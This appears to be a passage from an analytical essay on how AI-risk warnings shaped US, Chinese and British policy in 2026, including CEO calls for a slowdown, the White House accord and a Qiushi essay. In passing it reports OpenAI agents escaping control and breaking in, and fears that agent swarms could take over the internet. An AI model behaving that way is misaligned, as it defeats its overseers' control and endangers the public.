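On Saturday 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the heads of the four largest American laboratories backed a slower pace. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m., Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m. The last three were plainly responding to another company leader.

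In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved than OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. He didn't credit any outside campaign. He thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI had "made little sense" at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

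Outsiders still contributed something. When Amodei described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", he linked to METR's investigation of the incident. METR was reporting what had happened rather than issuing a warning, but a rival company couldn't easily accuse it of marketing.

The timing may have had more to do with outside pressure than with Amodei's two reasons. Berkowitz describes an industry facing midterm elections 51 days away, a public panicked by talk of doom and members of Congress begging the House speaker to keep them in session to act on AI. The companies might avoid rules written by others if they volunteered to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* also presents the essay as following Coxon's accusations. Nothing on the public record rules out that Amodei decided during the summer and published when he did because of Coxon.

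Concern about competition with China also limited Amodei's caution. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led China, because any further delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was proposing legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

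### "We can't pause"

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made his best-known statement against slowing down four days before the four executives spoke, so it was not a reply to them, though it sounds like one. On 8 September he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports this alongside Coxon's resignation, which came late the same day. Pachocki had published a plea for restraint that weekend, and Bessent may have had it in mind.

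Bessent had already expressed the same view by 24 June, a month before either the break-in or the employees' letter (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The US-China Commission had recommended racing for AGI as early as 2024. So the warnings of that summer were not why Bessent favored racing, but they did not change his mind either.

In early September the Trump administration won unanimous G20 support for guidelines favouring light regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." After the executives spoke, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

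But the same administration had been holding back American models for months. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, which prompted officials to start controlling access to models. By late July, Nolan reports, they had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. These controls limited who could use the models but did not stop anyone from training stronger ones, so a government determined to win the race could adopt them without contradicting itself.

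On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but left the companies to police themselves. None of the terms Basu describes would have slowed anyone down, and Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, which makes those failures its main cause, though the administration was facing elections and had also noticed the public's fear.

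### Guardrails with China

Bessent's tone changed during the autumn. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that in early October he criticised "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. By 10 November he was promoting a dialogue with China on superintelligence. He expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

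Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the alert system in September, when Trump still said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 20 November, after they met again in Shenzhen, he said the two countries were going to have "some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that China's record of the meeting was short and added little.

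Incidents were probably part of the reason for the talks, since an alert channel is a natural response to agents escaping over the summer. It is harder to say why Trump moved from reluctance to joint guardrails in two months. The executives' calls, the public alarm, the elections and the Chinese government's wishes may all have influenced him over that period, and he gave neither details of the guardrails nor his reasons for them.

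### *Qiushi* and Andy Burnham

Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay signed 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

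The essay cites events of 2026, including forged audio of politicians and automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities. It doesn't name the models that were escaping control, but the description fits OpenAI's agents. It also builds on a speech Xi gave on 17 July, four days before OpenAI's disclosure. In that speech he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays safe and controllable. The concern therefore predates the incident, though the incident may have sharpened the wording.

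Foreign warnings were reaching Chinese readers too. Three weeks before the essay appeared, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026) presented an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, who was attending a governance forum near Beijing. He asked what people should do if AI had a 20% chance of destroying them, a figure he attributed to scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The essay's writer may have read this interview or similar pieces. Miailhe also pointed out that an official Chinese safety framework published in September already covered loss of control, so the idea had Chinese sources as well.

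求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up published on the journal's website, called for keeping AI under human control at all times and giving industry room to experiment. Neither it nor the original essay proposed slowing down. Some readers took the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and Chinese companies kept developing AI. Zhipu, for example, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

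On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Coxon and *Qiushi* had all raised similar concerns, so his warning can't be traced to any one of them. Britain also has less to lose from caution, because it has little prospect of winning a race that Trump described as between China and the United States.

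### What 2026 does to the two accounts

Very few of the people who publicly favoured racing in 2026 seem to have reached that view because of a warning. Bessent already held it, and Trump's adviser David Sacks repeated the familiar argument that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Most of those who visibly changed their position, including Altman, Musk and some members of Congress, moved towards caution. If these people were typical, *q* was well below a quarter, and credible warnings helped.

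They probably weren't typical, since a politician frightened by AI says so in public, while an investor excited by it may invest without saying anything. In the same month as the executives' calls, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The METR author who had worried about investors in 2025 saw little sign that research had led them to invest in the laboratories, but that was one person's impression. The president was among the powerful listeners who favoured racing, even if there were only a few of them.

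The account that credits outsiders with linking the date to danger explains part of the change. Members of Congress became much more interested in restraint after Coxon spoke, though he was an insider until that day. Amodei and the employees' letter relied more on incidents and the companies' own laboratory measurements. OpenAI's pause in training, the one clear interruption of work at a leading company, followed a break-in by its own agents.

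The American government in September looks much like stage two of the valley. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China won is close to a definition of decisive strategic advantage, and he named China as the enemy. What followed fits less well, because as officials talked more about superintelligence, they kept racing but also added an alert channel and promised joint guardrails. The theory's defenders could say that Washington was starting to leave the valley. They could also say, with some justification, that these measures required almost no sacrifice and that the government had not yet faced a choice between safety and its lead.

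The *Qiushi* essay is harder to reconcile with the theory. It names AI as a possible threat to human survival, which should favour slowing down, but it recommends faster work on safety alongside continued growth. A government can apparently understand the danger well enough to publish a warning in its leading theoretical journal and still not slow down. The essay may overstate how alert the leadership is. If it doesn't, even highly credible warnings may not lead to caution unless each country also trusts the other to stop.

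### If the date passes and nothing happens

Warnings can also lose credibility if the danger is slow to arrive. The person who started the effective altruism movement's 2023 discussion of a backlash imagined a 2028 in which AGI was still decades away. They expected people to compare the warnings to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book about exhausting the world's resources that became a well-known example of failed predictions of doom. Fewer people would then be listening to the warnings just as the real danger approached.

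Some readers expected AI's progress to protect the warnings from ridicule, but another thought impressive products would increase it, because people would enjoy using them, see no catastrophe, and conclude that the "doomers" had delayed something wonderful and harmless. In a related complaint in January 2026, Amodei wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and that a backlash had been inevitable.

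A failed forecast can make a researcher's next warning ineffective even if listeners forgive most of the error. Suppose a minister believes a researcher is four times as likely to warn of danger when it exists as when it doesn't. A warning then raises the minister's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 31%. After a false alarm, the minister decides that the researcher is twice as likely as before to warn when there is no danger. The ratio falls to 2, and the next warning raises the estimate from 10% to only 18%. If the minister acts at 25%, that warning is not enough to prompt action.

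The loss may also affect the two kinds of listener unequally. A company that raced because of the forecast still has its data centres and engineers when the date passes, while a politician who turned to caution may have moved on to another subject. If the good done by cautious listeners is half as large as expected because it doesn't last, racers do six times as much harm as cautious listeners do good, rather than three times, and the break-even share falls from a quarter to a seventh.

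Researchers can limit the damage from a missed date by giving probabilities and explaining that the preparations are needed even if AGI takes decades. A forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 isn't wrong just because AGI hasn't arrived by then, although policymakers may remember only the year.

By September 2026, predictions of AGI seemed less likely to be proven wrong, since Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already declared that it had arrived. Forecasts of catastrophe were now at greater risk, such as the fear Coxon reported among AI developers that everyone might be dead by the end of the decade. Amodei's forecast has the nearest deadline, September 2027, because he said that a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If nothing like that has happened by then, the public will have trouble telling whether he was wrong about the danger or the precautions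 worked.
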